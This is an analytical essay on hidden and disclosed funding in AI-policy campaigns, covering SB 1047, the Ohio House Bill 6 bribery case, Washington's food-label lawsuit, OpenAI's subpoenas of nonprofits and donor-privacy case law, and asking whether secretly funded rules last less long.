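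In July 2024, a conflict of interest became public while California's legislature was still considering Senate Bill 1047. The bill, by Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take safety precautions and hire outside auditors. In California, a bill's sponsors include outside groups that formally back it, and one sponsor of this bill was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Critics pointed out that the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing AI systems and could have profited from the rules. Hendrycks gave up his stake and challenged the investors who opposed the bill to give up theirs.

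The next month the bill passed the Assembly by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed it in September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. He did not mention Gray Swan in his veto message. Given the comfortable votes and the unrelated reason for the veto, the conflict of interest probably had little effect on the bill.

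Altman's role at World raised the same problem as Hendrycks's at Gray Swan. Each man led an organisation that backed an AI rule and also had a role in a company that could sell products to help others comply with it. Hendrycks had the advantage that his stake was in a young company and so was easy to give up, and doing so removed the main ground for suspicion. Explaining the stake would have been less convincing, because a self-interested owner could have given the same explanation.

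Some accusations concern journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism places fellows in newsrooms, and its largest donor is Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* points out this funding and notes that negative headlines about AI tend to fit the concerns of effective altruists. But Tarbell itself discloses this donor. The article also acknowledges that negative headlines attract more readers, which would give newsrooms a reason to write them regardless of who paid the reporter. A researcher could test whether the money changes the coverage by comparing the fellows' articles with those by other reporters in the same newsrooms on the same subjects.

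The Bull Moose Project, a group hostile to the AI safety movement, makes a broader accusation in *The $43 Billion Machine*, which alleges that effective altruist donors and people connected to Anthropic have "quietly built" a political and philanthropic machine. The figure combines $5.9 billion that donors have already given with $37.8 billion that they have promised, so about 86 percent of it hasn't been given yet. The report also describes these promises as public, which fits poorly with "quietly". Its figure for political giving is $611 million, about 10 percent of the money already given.

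The allegation about Humans First, an AI safety group aimed at conservatives, is more serious because it concerns the group's origins. *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, published in The Dossier, a newsletter opposed to AI regulation, alleges that two people from the AI safety movement, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, incorporated the group in California without announcing the connection. According to the article, they then recruited a correspondent from Steve Bannon's show *War Room* as a co-founder and got Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck to sign the founding document. Sacks repeated the accusation and called the group a "censorship power play". One member, a conservative and effective altruist, complained that this misrepresented the campaign.

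If The Dossier's account is right, Humans First is the safety side's closest equivalent to OpenAI's coalition, since both presented a sympathetic group and said little about who had organised it. The newsletter goes too far when it treats this as proof that the group's conservatives are fake, because people can join for their own reasons whoever filed the paperwork. But a Republican legislator who had seen the group as a sign of spontaneous worry among conservatives would have good reason to discount it.

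### Is an allegation as damaging as proof?

Many funding accusations are never as well documented as the OpenAI case, in which reporters had emails, a filing and members who resigned. Both sides make such accusations. In September 2026, *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) described a sudden wave of online attacks on former AI company employees and safety groups after a widely shared resignation. The attackers accused their targets of running a paid influence campaign. Johnston replied that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks, and pointed to tabloid articles that looked planted. Johnston conceded that many well-funded groups do promote warnings about AI. Articles that look planted are weaker evidence than the Standard had in the OpenAI case, though Model Republic's findings on influencers two months later made Johnston's accusation more plausible.

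An accusation should change people's minds only to the extent that accusers are more likely to accuse the guilty than the innocent. In an invented example, a voter believes that 5 percent of local groups opposing a certain kind of project take secret foreign money. Supporters of the projects accuse 80 percent of the guilty groups and 60 percent of the innocent ones, because they risk nothing by accusing. Reporters, who have to check, publish payment records for half of the guilty groups and, by mistake, for 1 percent of the innocent ones.

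| What the voter hears about a group | Chance that it takes foreign money |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| An accusation from the projects' supporters | 6.6% |
| A report with payment records | 72% |

By this measure, proof raises suspicion by 67 points and an accusation raises it by only 1.6. But accusations are much easier to make. Accusing about 43 groups creates as much total suspicion as proving one case, and 93 percent of the accused groups would be innocent. Voters who don't allow for how freely accusers make these claims would become far more suspicious than this.

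Groups that keep their donors secret also can't easily defend themselves against false accusations, even if they have nothing embarrassing to hide. If someone alleged that a foreign company was among Public First Action's unnamed donors, the group's denial would prove little, because a guilty group would deny it too. To prove the allegation false, it would have to name the donors it had promised not to name. Build American AI is in the same position. A group with a complete public donor list could answer by pointing to the list.

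The best-known accusation of foreign funding in AI politics is that China pays for opposition to data centres. The accusation doesn't seem to have helped the industry much with voters. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states in November 2026, and 40 of them went against the industry.

The vote results don't show how much the accusation affected voters. The opponents might have won by even larger margins without it, and counting wins can't reveal an effect of a few points when one side wins nearly everything. There is also reason to expect a small effect here, because people voting on a building near their homes can judge its noise, its water use and its effect on their electricity bills, and may know the campaign's organisers personally. The funding of the opposition matters most to people who lack such information. Voters can judge much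 less for themselves about a rule on safety plans for AI models, so the same accusation could do more damage there.

### Hypocrisy and self-interest

Companies that hide their role in a campaign draw criticism for self-interest, because people assume they expect to gain from the rule and don't want anyone to notice. Groups that campaign for openness but hide their donors look hypocritical. Public First Action, for example, campaigns for transparency while passing unnamed donors' money to its super PACs.

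The secrecy was partly a choice. Transformer noted in April 2026 that some individuals had given directly to Public First Action's super PACs under their own names, including Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, and Peter Lofgren, a researcher there. Other donors may have had stronger reasons to avoid publicity, but the group hasn't disclosed any.

Hypocrisy is a poor argument against the rules the group wants. Whether AI developers should publish their safety plans depends on the risks and costs, and a secretive donor can be right about both. The hypocrisy is more likely to do damage in debate, where a company that opposes a disclosure rule can ask why developers should reveal their safety plans when the rule's supporters won't reveal their donors. Transformer's point that the two kinds of secrecy cause different harms is a reasonable answer, but it takes longer to explain.

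A funder's self-interest bears more directly than its secrecy on whether to believe its message. If a company would have praised a rule regardless of its merits, exposing its funding removes the credibility it gained by hiding. A donor who fears AI and hides for privacy has probably told the truth about those fears. By this reasoning, exposure should hurt a company's arguments more than a cause group's.

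But cause groups have more to lose from exposure than companies, which may not have much of a reputation for public spirit. Exposure could take away some of the leniency that Rasmussen and Reher found people show cause groups. The safety side can also be accused of self-interest, because Anthropic, the only donor Public First Action has publicly identified, sells AI. A critic can argue that strict rules would burden Anthropic's smaller rivals, or that a reputation for safety helps it win customers.

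The industry side has also become easier to accuse of hypocrisy. Sacks attacked the funding of the safety movement and also backs Innovation Council Action, which doesn't publish its donors. OpenAI subpoenaed some of its critics about their funding, and months later its coalition sent emails that left out the company's name. People on both sides have now demanded to know who funds their opponents, so both sides are open to the charge when they don't disclose their own funding.

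The available numbers don't show that secrecy hurt either side much. Public First Action kept raising money after Transformer's criticism, and its transfers to its super PACs had more than quadrupled by November, so the criticism evidently didn't deter its donors or staff. OpenAI's coalition lost two of its fourteen members, and the company ended up supporting a popular law. These figures measure different things at different times, so they can't establish which side lost more, and none measures public opinion.

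To test the effect of hypocrisy fairly, researchers could describe the same group, with the same wealthy backer hidden behind the same nonprofit, and vary only whether the group had campaigned for AI companies to be more open. Participants would separately rate the group's honesty and the rule it supported. If hypocrisy lowered only the honesty rating, it would hurt the group's reputation but not the rule. If it also lowered the rule's rating, the safety side would have a practical reason to disclose more than the law requires.

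The known cases probably understate the effect a major exposure could have, because reporters mostly found funders who had left evidence of their role. OpenAI had registered its committee with the state, Open Philanthropy had published its grants, and Build American AI's agency had sent offers to creators who were free to talk. None of these reports identified the original donors to a nonprofit that had kept them off every public record. The donors who gave most of Build American AI's and Public First Action's money remain unnamed, and neither group has yet faced the consequences of having them named.

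## Do rules won with hidden money last less long?

Lawmakers change or repeal many laws even when nobody questioned who funded the campaigns for them, so the repeal of a rule won with hidden money is weak evidence that the money was to blame. The political scientists Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell followed federal programmes after Congress created them. Eric Patashnik, who studies what happens to reforms after they pass, summarised their findings on a Niskanen Center podcast. He said that in each of its first ten years, a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of ending or changing substantially, and a 1 percent chance of ending. Over a decade, that adds up to a 34 to 40 percent chance of ending or changing substantially. Programmes that get through the first decade are much safer.

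### What makes a law last

Patashnik's book *Reforms at Risk* covers areas such as taxes, farm subsidies, airline deregulation and emissions trading, according to a summary from Brown University. Where reforms lasted, businesses had made investments that paid off only if the reforms stayed, new groups had come to depend on them, and their old opponents had weakened or split. Later governments that disliked these reforms then found them hard to reverse.

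Patashnik doesn't think public opinion at the time of passage predicts a law's future well, because most laws are complicated and few people follow them. Organised interests matter more, since they notice the burdens a law puts on them even when those are hidden in regulations. Prominent issues are a partial exception. In the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, the popular protection for people with pre-existing conditions survived, while the unpopular requirement to buy insurance did not.

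Scheffler (2024) describes how Congress and the courts repealed or cut back several of that law's most consequential provisions, some before they took effect and some with little public attention. Scheffler attributes this partly to "enactment-entrenchment tradeoffs", choices that help a law pass but can make it easier to undo. For example, the act's main benefits started three or four years after it passed, which kept its official cost down but meant that people saw its costs first.

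The politics of a law's passage also matters. *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (Maltzman and Shipan 2008) found that Congress is more likely to amend a law if it passed under divided government or when the House and Senate disagreed ideologically. Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead's *Congress in Reverse*, as Patashnik describes it, found that a bill supported by the whole majority party is more likely to be repealed than one supported by half of each party. Both findings can be true, since a compromise may be safe from repeal because neither party hates it, yet attract amendments because neither party got what it wanted.

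These studies don't examine where a campaign's money came from or whether people thought lawmakers had made the law properly. Public opinion at passage comes closest, but it measures popularity. If anything, the research suggests that hidden money could make a rule last longer, because laws need defenders with a lot at stake in them, and people who secretly pay for a rule often have such a stake.

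The research also suggests that AI safety rules would be fragile even if every donor were public. Patashnik lists widely spread benefits and concentrated costs as a warning sign. A law requiring safety plans puts costs on a handful of AI developers and benefits everyone else a little, mostly by preventing accidents. A federal law displacing state AI rules would do roughly the reverse, so the companies that gained would defend it, although state governments would be organised opponents.

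A safety rule could still gain defenders, because auditors, companies that sell testing tools, and developers that had already paid to comply would have reasons to resist repeal. Critics of California's SB 1047 treated Dan Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan as a reason to distrust the bill. If the bill had become law, such stakes would have helped it survive. The same financial interest can therefore make a rule seem less legitimate and help it last longer.

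### Ohio's House Bill 6

In 2019, Ohio passed House Bill 6, which made electricity customers subsidise two nuclear plants then run by a subsidiary of the utility FirstEnergy. The bill also supported solar projects and two old coal plants, and cut the state's renewable energy and efficiency requirements, as Dickinson Wright's *Ohio Enacts Sweeping Energy Legislation* explains.

FirstEnergy secretly supplied about $60 million, which federal prosecutors said helped Larry Householder's chosen candidates win seats in the Ohio House, helped him become speaker, and then helped pass the bill (ABC News, *Utility will pay $20 million to avoid prosecution in Ohio bribery scheme*). In a 2021 settlement, the company admitted paying millions of dollars to an elected official through a 501(c)(4) nonprofit in return for nuclear legislation. It also admitted using such nonprofits, including one it controlled,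 to conceal the source of the payments. The settlement included a $230 million penalty (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Ohio, *FirstEnergy charged federally, agrees to terms of deferred prosecution settlement*).

The bill was contested long before any of this came out. It passed the Senate by 19 votes to 12 and the House by 51 to 38, one vote more than it needed, according to Ballotpedia's *Ohio Surcharges for Nuclear, Coal, and Solar Subsidies*. Within a week of the signing, opponents filed a petition for a referendum to overturn it.

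Hidden money then helped to protect the law. According to the federal charges, the nonprofit Generation Now spent more than $549,000 on signature-collection firms to keep them from working for the referendum campaign. A lobbyist said he had "hired them to not work". Someone allegedly offered one signature collector $2,500 and a plane ticket out of Ohio. Another group told voters not to "allow China control over Ohio", an early version of the accusation that opponents of data centres now face. Authorities put the cost of the whole effort to stop the referendum at $38 million.

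The campaign collected 221,092 of the 265,774 signatures it needed, according to Statehouse News Bureau's *Anti-Nuclear Bailout Group Argues for More Time to Collect Signatures* (2019). Besides hidden money, it faced a delay in getting its petition approved. The state attorney general rejected the first summary as unfair or untruthful, and a new one wasn't approved until August 29. The campaign said it lost up to 38 of its 90 days this way. It gathered roughly 4,200 signatures a day in the remaining time, so another 11 days would have closed the gap. Because some signatures always fail verification, 11 days would probably not have been enough, but the full 38 might have been.

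Federal agents arrested Householder in July 2020. Different parts of the law then lasted for very different lengths of time:

| Part of House Bill 6 | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Guaranteed revenue for FirstEnergy | FirstEnergy agreed in early 2021 not to collect it; repealed in March 2021 |
| Nuclear subsidies | The Ohio Supreme Court paused them in December 2020; repealed in March 2021 |
| Charges to support the coal plants | Repealed in a law that took effect in August 2025 |
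| Cuts to renewable and efficiency requirements | Survived both repeals |

Nuclear News' *Ohio bill repealing nuclear subsidies signed by governor* (2021) reports that the first repeal passed the House by 86 votes to 7 and the Senate unanimously. Less than two years earlier, 51 representatives had voted for the subsidies.

The bribery case clearly had a lot to do with this, but it wasn't enough. More than six months after the arrests, the Republicans who controlled both chambers still couldn't agree on whether to repeal or replace the law. By then the law had lost its most obvious defender as well as its reputation. Gillispie and Smyth, in *Owners of 2 Ohio Nuclear Plants May Decline Subsidies*, report that a lobbyist for Energy Harbor, the nuclear plants' new owner, had told a legislator the company wanted the option of refusing the money, because subsidies might put it at a disadvantage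 in the regional electricity market. Energy Harbor had also spent $800 million buying back its own shares, which made it hard to argue that the plants needed help.

The coal charges came from the same law but lasted more than four years longer. Canary Media's *Ohio finally ends subsidies for two scandal-linked coal plants* describes several failed repeal bills. The plants belonged to the parent companies of Ohio's regulated utilities, which still wanted the money. Together with earlier payments, the charges came to more than $683 million. The repeal finally passed as part of a broader bill that also changed utility taxes and electricity competition rules, according to the Ohio House's *House Bill 15* (2025). Sean Patrick Brennan, a state representative behind the provision, called the subsidy "corruption-tainted" in a statement on the Ohio House's *HB 15* (2025) page, so the scandal was still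 a useful argument. But most of the money already paid was not refunded. In July 2026, Marietta Times' *Ohio Supreme Court upholds utility commission decision allowing coal plant bailout fee* (2026) reported that challengers had lost a case over roughly $115 million of alleged overcharges.

The comparison between the nuclear and coal subsidies suggests that organised support mattered more than how the law was made. The comparison is imperfect because the coal charges were less tainted. The bribes were meant to secure help for FirstEnergy's nuclear plants, and state regulators had allowed some utilities to charge for the coal plants since 2017. Legislators may have punished the company that paid the bribes and left the other beneficiaries alone.

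Secrecy alone seems to have done little to weaken the bill. Reporters and legislators knew in 2019 that Generation Now didn't disclose its donors, and the bill passed anyway. In 2020, evidence emerged that the money had bought official action, a serious crime. A jury later convicted Householder, who got 20 years in prison. Prosecutors reindicted two former FirstEnergy executives in June 2026 after a mistrial, according to ABC News' *Ex-FirstEnergy executives reindicted in Ohio in $60 million corruption scheme* (2026). An AI company that legally gave money to a nonprofit would not expose a rule to a scandal like this, even if someone leaked the company's name.

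### Washington State's food labels

The Washington case involved no bribery, so it is a better guide to the effects of concealment alone. In 2013, Washington voters considered Initiative 522, which would have required labels on genetically engineered food. The Grocery Manufacturers Association, a trade group whose members included PepsiCo, Nestlé and Coca-Cola, opposed it.

The group had a recent reason to hide its members' names. In *State of Washington v. Grocery Manufacturers Association*, Chief Justice González (2022) recounts that many members had openly opposed a similar Californian measure, Proposition 37, in 2012, and that some had faced a public backlash. For the Washington campaign, the association collected members' money in an account called Defense of Brands and donated in its own name. Staff wrote that this would "provide anonymity and eliminate state filing requirements for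 contributing members." The association raised more than $14 million and gave $11 million to the campaign against the initiative.

The state sued before the vote. The association then registered as a political committee "under duress", 224 days late, and reported its donors shortly before the election. The initiative lost by about 51 to 49 percent. Proposition 37 had lost by about the same margin the year before, when the companies' names were public from the start. Hiding the names therefore made no visible difference to the result. But the two states have different voters, and the late disclosure could have cancelled out whatever the association gained by hiding them.

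The lawsuit took eight years. A trial judge set a $6 million penalty and tripled it because the concealment was intentional. The association appealed, lost, and was preparing to go to the US Supreme Court when it agreed to a settlement that did not reopen the vote. It paid $6 million to the state and $3 million to food charities and apologised to voters, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General's *Campaign finance penalty believed to be largest in U.S. history*.

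The association had campaigned to stop a rule, and that rule has still not been adopted. Meanwhile, Vermont passed its own labelling law, which took effect on July 1, 2016. Four weeks later, on July 29, President Obama signed the *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016), which stopped states from setting their own labelling requirements, as Keller and Heckman's *President Obama Signs S. 764 into Law* explains.

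So a state's openly passed law disappeared almost at once, while the result that food companies had secretly paid for got federal protection. Washington State's lawsuit against the association, by then almost three years old, didn't stop Congress. Food companies and farm groups had a straightforward argument for one national rule. They didn't want to print different labels for different states. The AI industry makes nearly the same argument against what it calls a patchwork of state laws.

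Supporters of labelling did get a mandatory national standard in exchange, though many of them thought it was weak. In October 2025, a federal appeals court strengthened it by ruling that the Agriculture Department had misread the statute when it left out highly refined foods, so the standard will have to cover them, according to Eichenberger. The ruling had nothing to do with who had funded any campaign. For AI, the wording of a federal standard could matter more in the long run than the campaign that produced it.

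### Stablecoins and open money

The cryptocurrency industry mostly disclosed the money it spent on political influence. Fairshake, its main super PAC, and affiliated groups spent more than $130 million on the 2024 elections. Fairshake's public filings listed its main donors, including Andreessen Horowitz and the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. In July 2025, Congress passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates companies that issue stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The Senate vote was 68 to 30 and the House vote 308 to 122.

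Fairshake's donors were disclosed, unlike those in Ohio, but most voters did not notice them because the group's ads rarely mentioned crypto and few Americans had heard of it. Legislators, reporters and rival lobbyists, however, could find out exactly who was paying and what they wanted. The law's opponents therefore had no hidden donor to uncover later, and they had the chance to make their case before the vote.

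The law still drew objections. Within weeks of the signing, bank trade associations asked Congress to close a gap in it. Stablecoin issuers can't pay interest, but the banks worried that crypto exchanges would pay customers rewards that amounted to the same thing and draw deposits away from them. Democrats objected to the Trump family's stablecoin business. Both disputes were based on public facts, and disclosing Fairshake's donors did not settle them.

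The act is too new for anyone to know whether it will last, since it may not take full effect until January 2027. Its prospects are good by Patashnik's standards, because both parties voted for it and companies are investing on the assumption that it will stay. But a stablecoin law with the same votes and investors would have had good prospects even if Fairshake's donors had been secret. If the act survives another ten years, that would be evidence that openly funded rules can last, but weak evidence about whether the openness helped.

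### What has happened to AI rules so far

California's SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. Most of the changes came before it passed, because it is a narrower replacement for SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed. It dropped the outside auditors, among other things, and relied on disclosure, as an expert group Newsom convened after the veto had recommended. Anthropic publicly endorsed the bill. Public First Action, the safety side's main source of hidden campaign money, became active only after Newsom signed the bill. The nonprofits that campaigned for SB 53 didn't have to publish their donors, so hidden money can't be ruled out, but there is no public evidence that it shaped the law.

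New York's RAISE Act changed more. The legislature passed it in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. The amended law is much closer to California's, as the industry wanted, and applies from January 2027.

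Before Governor Hochul of New York decided what to do with the act, the super PAC Leading the Future announced that it would oppose Alex Bores, one of the act's sponsors. But the super PAC's donors were public, and news reports at the time covered the governor's demands for changes. The industry's nonprofit, Build American AI, was also running ads for a national standard with money from donors it did not name. No public evidence connects those ads to Hochul's changes, and a governor negotiating with large employers in her state has enough ordinary reasons to want a milder law.

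The European Union's AI Act is the clearest case of a rule losing requirements, at least temporarily, before they applied. Its duties for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit decisions, were due to start on August 2, 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect six days earlier and postponed them to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

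The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late. Some member states had also been slow to appoint regulators. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had publicly asked for a delay the year before. Europe has no equivalent of the American super PAC, and its lobbying register asks organisations to declare their budgets and funding. Those declarations can be incomplete, but the companies had little need to hide. Critics of the Omnibus mostly complained that the Commission had moved too fast and had not done a full impact assessment. These procedural complaints could hurt the law's legitimacy even if all lobbying spending were public.

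Hidden money has had its most visible role in the American push for federal preemption of state AI laws, but that push has so far produced no statute whose lifespan anyone could study. In July 2025, before Leading the Future existed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. A second attempt, tied to the annual defence bill, failed in December, when Build American AI was already running issue ads. President Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but such an order can't cancel a state law by itself.

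The RAISE Act and the AI Act both changed before companies had to comply with them, which fits what happened to the Affordable Care Act. A rule that takes effect long after it passes has opponents from the first day but few people who benefit until enforcement begins. Companies also fight hardest while they can still avoid the cost of compliance. Once a developer has hired staff and written its safety plans, it saves less from repeal and may prefer that its competitors face the same requirements. Whether an AI rule lasts probably depends more on its start date than on whether its supporters' donors are revealed.

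### Accepted rules and locked-in rules

How long a rule lasts is an unreliable sign of whether people accept it, because lawmakers can make a rule hard to change. Legal scholars call this entrenchment. For example, critics objected that the child-safety ballot measure OpenAI and Common Sense Media proposed in January 2026 would write the rules into California's constitution, and that the legislature would then need a two-thirds vote to change them.

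If voters had passed it, the measure might still have been in force in 2040. Its survival could have meant that Californians liked it, or only that opponents could never raise their support in the legislature from 55 percent to the required 67. The second possibility is serious because AI develops so quickly. Rules written around the chatbots of 2026 could become useless within a few years, and a company that preferred weak rules would be happy to keep them.

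PG&E's Proposition 16 would have used the same two-thirds requirement against towns that wanted public electricity. Entrenchment can also protect consumers. Proposition 103, which Ralph Nader backed against the insurers in 1988, lets the legislature amend it only to further its purposes, and only by a two-thirds vote or with the voters' approval. It passed narrowly and is still in force. Without that clause, insurers could have spent decades lobbying the legislature for changes, with far less public attention than the ballot fight drew.

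Secrecy makes entrenchment more worrying because voters who don't know who wrote a rule are less likely to wonder why it is so hard to change. But OpenAI's role in the measure was public, and critics could find the entrenchment by reading the text.

The sponsors dropped the measure in favour of ordinary legislation, SB 1119, which a simple majority can change. This makes the new law easier to weaken but also a better test of acceptance. If it survives several legislative sessions in which AI companies ask for looser rules, that will be a reasonable sign that legislators think their constituents want it, though an imperfect one, since some laws survive through neglect.

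### The cases people find out about

Known cases of hidden funding overrepresent contested rules, because reporters, prosecutors and rival campaigns look hardest at the funding of rules that people are already fighting over. Opponents of House Bill 6 had tried to overturn it a year before the arrests. Washington State sued in the middle of an election campaign. Child-safety groups were already arguing about OpenAI's ballot measure when the San Francisco Standard looked into the coalition.

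An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose hidden money helped win 1,000 rules, and neither the money nor its exposure affects how long they last. Within ten years, lawmakers repeal or rewrite 60 percent of the 200 controversial rules and 30 percent of the 800 obscure ones. Overall, 36 percent of the rules change, close to the normal rate for federal programmes. Investigators expose the funding of half of the controversial rules and 5 percent of the obscure ones.

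| | Rules | Repealed or rewritten | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding exposed | 140 | 72 | 51% |
| Funding still hidden | 860 | 288 | 33% |

A researcher comparing the two rows would conclude that exposure makes rules much more likely to fall, even though it had no effect in this example. Ohio and Washington are in the first row. Many successful uses of hidden money would be in the second, where nobody knows to look for them. FirstEnergy would probably be there too if federal investigators had not been recording the people it paid.

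A rule's decline can also lead to the exposure of its hidden funding. Once a law is unpopular, legislators who want to abandon it have a reason to ask who paid for it, and insiders have less reason to keep quiet. A list of scandals followed by repeals would then overstate the effect of exposure, because the law's unpopularity helped cause both.

A fairer study would start with a set of rules, for example every state ballot measure on technology or energy over 20 years, and only then measure how much of the money behind each one came from unnamed donors. Researchers could record how close the vote was, which party passed the rule, whether organised groups benefited, and how hard the rule was to amend, then compare rules that were similar in those respects but funded differently. Fully hidden donors would still be missing, but campaign filings usually show that money came from a nonprofit even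 when they don't name the nonprofit's donors.

The study would have to be large to detect a modest effect. If 4.5 percent of rules change each year, about 37 percent change within a decade. Suppose hidden money raised the yearly rate by a fifth, to 5.4 percent. About 43 percent would then change within a decade, and researchers would need roughly 1,150 rules won with hidden money and as many won without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. If hidden money doubled the yearly rate, about 65 rules of each kind would be enough. AI laws are too few and too new for either test, so for some time the evidence will have to come from older areas of policy.

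## Is there a good case for secrecy, and would disclosure make AI rules more trusted?

US courts have protected some anonymous donors since the 1950s, for reasons that could apply to either side of the AI fight. The case for donor privacy is that people have a right to join together for a cause, that publishing their names exposes them to retaliation that scares others away, and that the public should judge an argument by its merits, whoever paid for it.

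### The right to associate

In 1956, Alabama demanded that the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, hand over the names of its members in the state. Members whose names had already become public had lost jobs and received threats. The US Supreme Court ruled unanimously in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958) that the group could keep its list private, because people who feared exposure would leave or never join.

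The court has since extended this protection well beyond civil rights groups. California used to make charities send the state a confidential list of their largest donors, to help it find fraud. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the court struck down the requirement 6–3, mainly because the state collected lists from nearly every charity and rarely used them. In April 2026 the court ruled 9–0 for First Choice, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women, after New Jersey's attorney general subpoenaed its donors' names, addresses and employers. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026), in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, explain that the subpoena harmed the group by making people less likely to give, even before any court had enforced it. An official's promise to keep the names confidential doesn't remove that harm.

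These cases concerned membership lists and charity records, and the court has treated money spent on elections differently. It upheld the disclosure of campaign donors in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), and eight of nine justices upheld disclosure again in *Citizens United*. The government must show that a disclosure requirement is substantially related to a sufficiently important interest, such as informing voters about who is speaking, and *Bonta* added that the law must be narrowly tailored. The League of Women Voters, which supports disclosure, says election laws easily meet this test.

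The right to associate gives much stronger protection to someone who donates to a think tank that studies AI than to someone whose donation ends up in a super PAC.

### Retaliation, and judging arguments by their merits

Some donors do suffer when their names become public. Brendan Eich resigned as chief executive of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, in 2014 after protests over his $1,000 gift to California's 2008 campaign against same-sex marriage. The Center for Arizona Policy, a conservative nonprofit, argued its case against a state disclosure law one day after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk. Its *Victory as Arizona Supreme Court Allows Prop 211 Challenge to Proceed* warned of private citizens "becoming targets". In AI, an engineer who funds a campaign for stricter rules might worry about a boss who opposes them, and an investor who funds lighter rules might worry about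 a boycott like QuitGPT's.

The dangers donors face from disclosure vary widely. In her *Bonta* dissent, quoted in the Arizona Supreme Court's *Center for Arizona Policy v. Arizona Secretary of State* (2026), Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected that the majority gave donors "only too happy to publicize their names" the same protection as NAACP members who feared violence. The risk of retaliation supports an exemption for people who can show a real danger, which is much narrower than secrecy for everyone. Some of what donors call retaliation, such as criticism or a boycott, is other people exercising their own freedom of speech.

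The *Federalist Papers* are a famous precedent for the idea that arguments should stand on their merits. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published them under the name Publius, and readers could weigh the case for the US Constitution without knowing who had written it. This works when the whole argument is on the page and readers have the time and knowledge to check it. Voters often lack that time and knowledge, and many of the AI super PACs' ads contained no argument about AI.

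### OpenAI's subpoenas

OpenAI gave supporters of donor privacy a good example in 2025, when it subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits, several of which had criticised its plan to restructure as a for-profit company. It issued the subpoenas while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder who now runs a competitor.

OpenAI suspected that competitors were funding its critics. Encode, an AI policy group with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was reasonable to ask why, since Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Ann O'Leary, then a lawyer for OpenAI, said the groups "duck, dodge, bob, and weave on who is really funding them", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

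The subpoena to Encode covered much more than Musk. *OpenAI #15*, a commentary by the blogger thezvi that is hostile to the company, reproduces the subpoena's nine requests. One concerned donations from Musk, but another sought the identity of everyone who had given Encode money, with amounts and dates. A third sought all documents about SB 53, the California AI law that Encode was working on. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, says the subpoena arrived while legislators were still debating the bill. Kwon replied that lawyers routinely start with broad wording and then negotiate it down, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53.

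The groups denied any link to Musk. Calvin said Musk didn't fund Encode and had never spoken to it. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which received a similar demand, said that if OpenAI had simply asked about Musk's money, he would have answered "man I wish". One of OpenAI's clues was that the chair of another group lived in a house belonging to a company called Tesla Place. The couple who owned the house told the San Francisco Standard that they had named the company after the street, which used to be Tesla Street.

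A sheriff's deputy served Calvin at home at dinner time, though OpenAI says its law firm's vendor had called ahead. Calvin called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life. Johnston said that complying would in practice have meant listing every journalist, congressional office and former employee the Midas Project had spoken to about the restructuring. These are the groups' own accounts, and they don't include legal bills or lost donations. Encode objected to handing over private communications and says OpenAI never answered. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*.

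The episode makes the fear of retaliation more credible. A rich company used a lawsuit to ask small critics about their donors and contacts, which gives potential donors to such groups a reason to hesitate. But if Encode had published a full list of its donors, the company would have lost its stated reason for asking, although it might have found another.

The judge could assess the arguments in Encode's brief without a donor list, because their soundness didn't depend on who had funded the brief. Federal appeals courts have long asked outside groups the narrower question of whether one of the parties paid for their brief. OpenAI could have asked the same thing.

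Disclosure laws can use spending thresholds to separate a three-person group that writes briefs from a nonprofit that puts $24.3 million into election ads. Encode's brief wouldn't have triggered any of the laws below that deal only with election ads.

### Tracing money to its source

Arizona's Proposition 211, which 72 percent of voters approved in 2022, targets pass-throughs. According to the Arizona Supreme Court, the law covers groups that take donations and spend more than $50,000 on ads in statewide campaigns, or more than $25,000 in other campaigns, during an election cycle.

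Such a group must tell its donors that it may use their money for campaign ads and may have to name them. Donors have 21 days to refuse, and if they do, the group can't spend their money on ads. The group then reports everyone who gave more than $5,000 of the remaining money, including people who gave through another organisation. Its ads must name its top three original donors. Money counts as original only if a person or business earned it, so a nonprofit that passes on gifts doesn't count as an original donor. The law also keeps a donor's name private if publishing it would probably put them or their family at serious risk of physical harm.

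Suppose an investor gives $1 million to one nonprofit, which gives it to a second, which buys ads about a state ballot measure on AI. Ordinary reporting rules might make the money traceable only to the first nonprofit, but under Arizona's law, the second nonprofit should report the investor.

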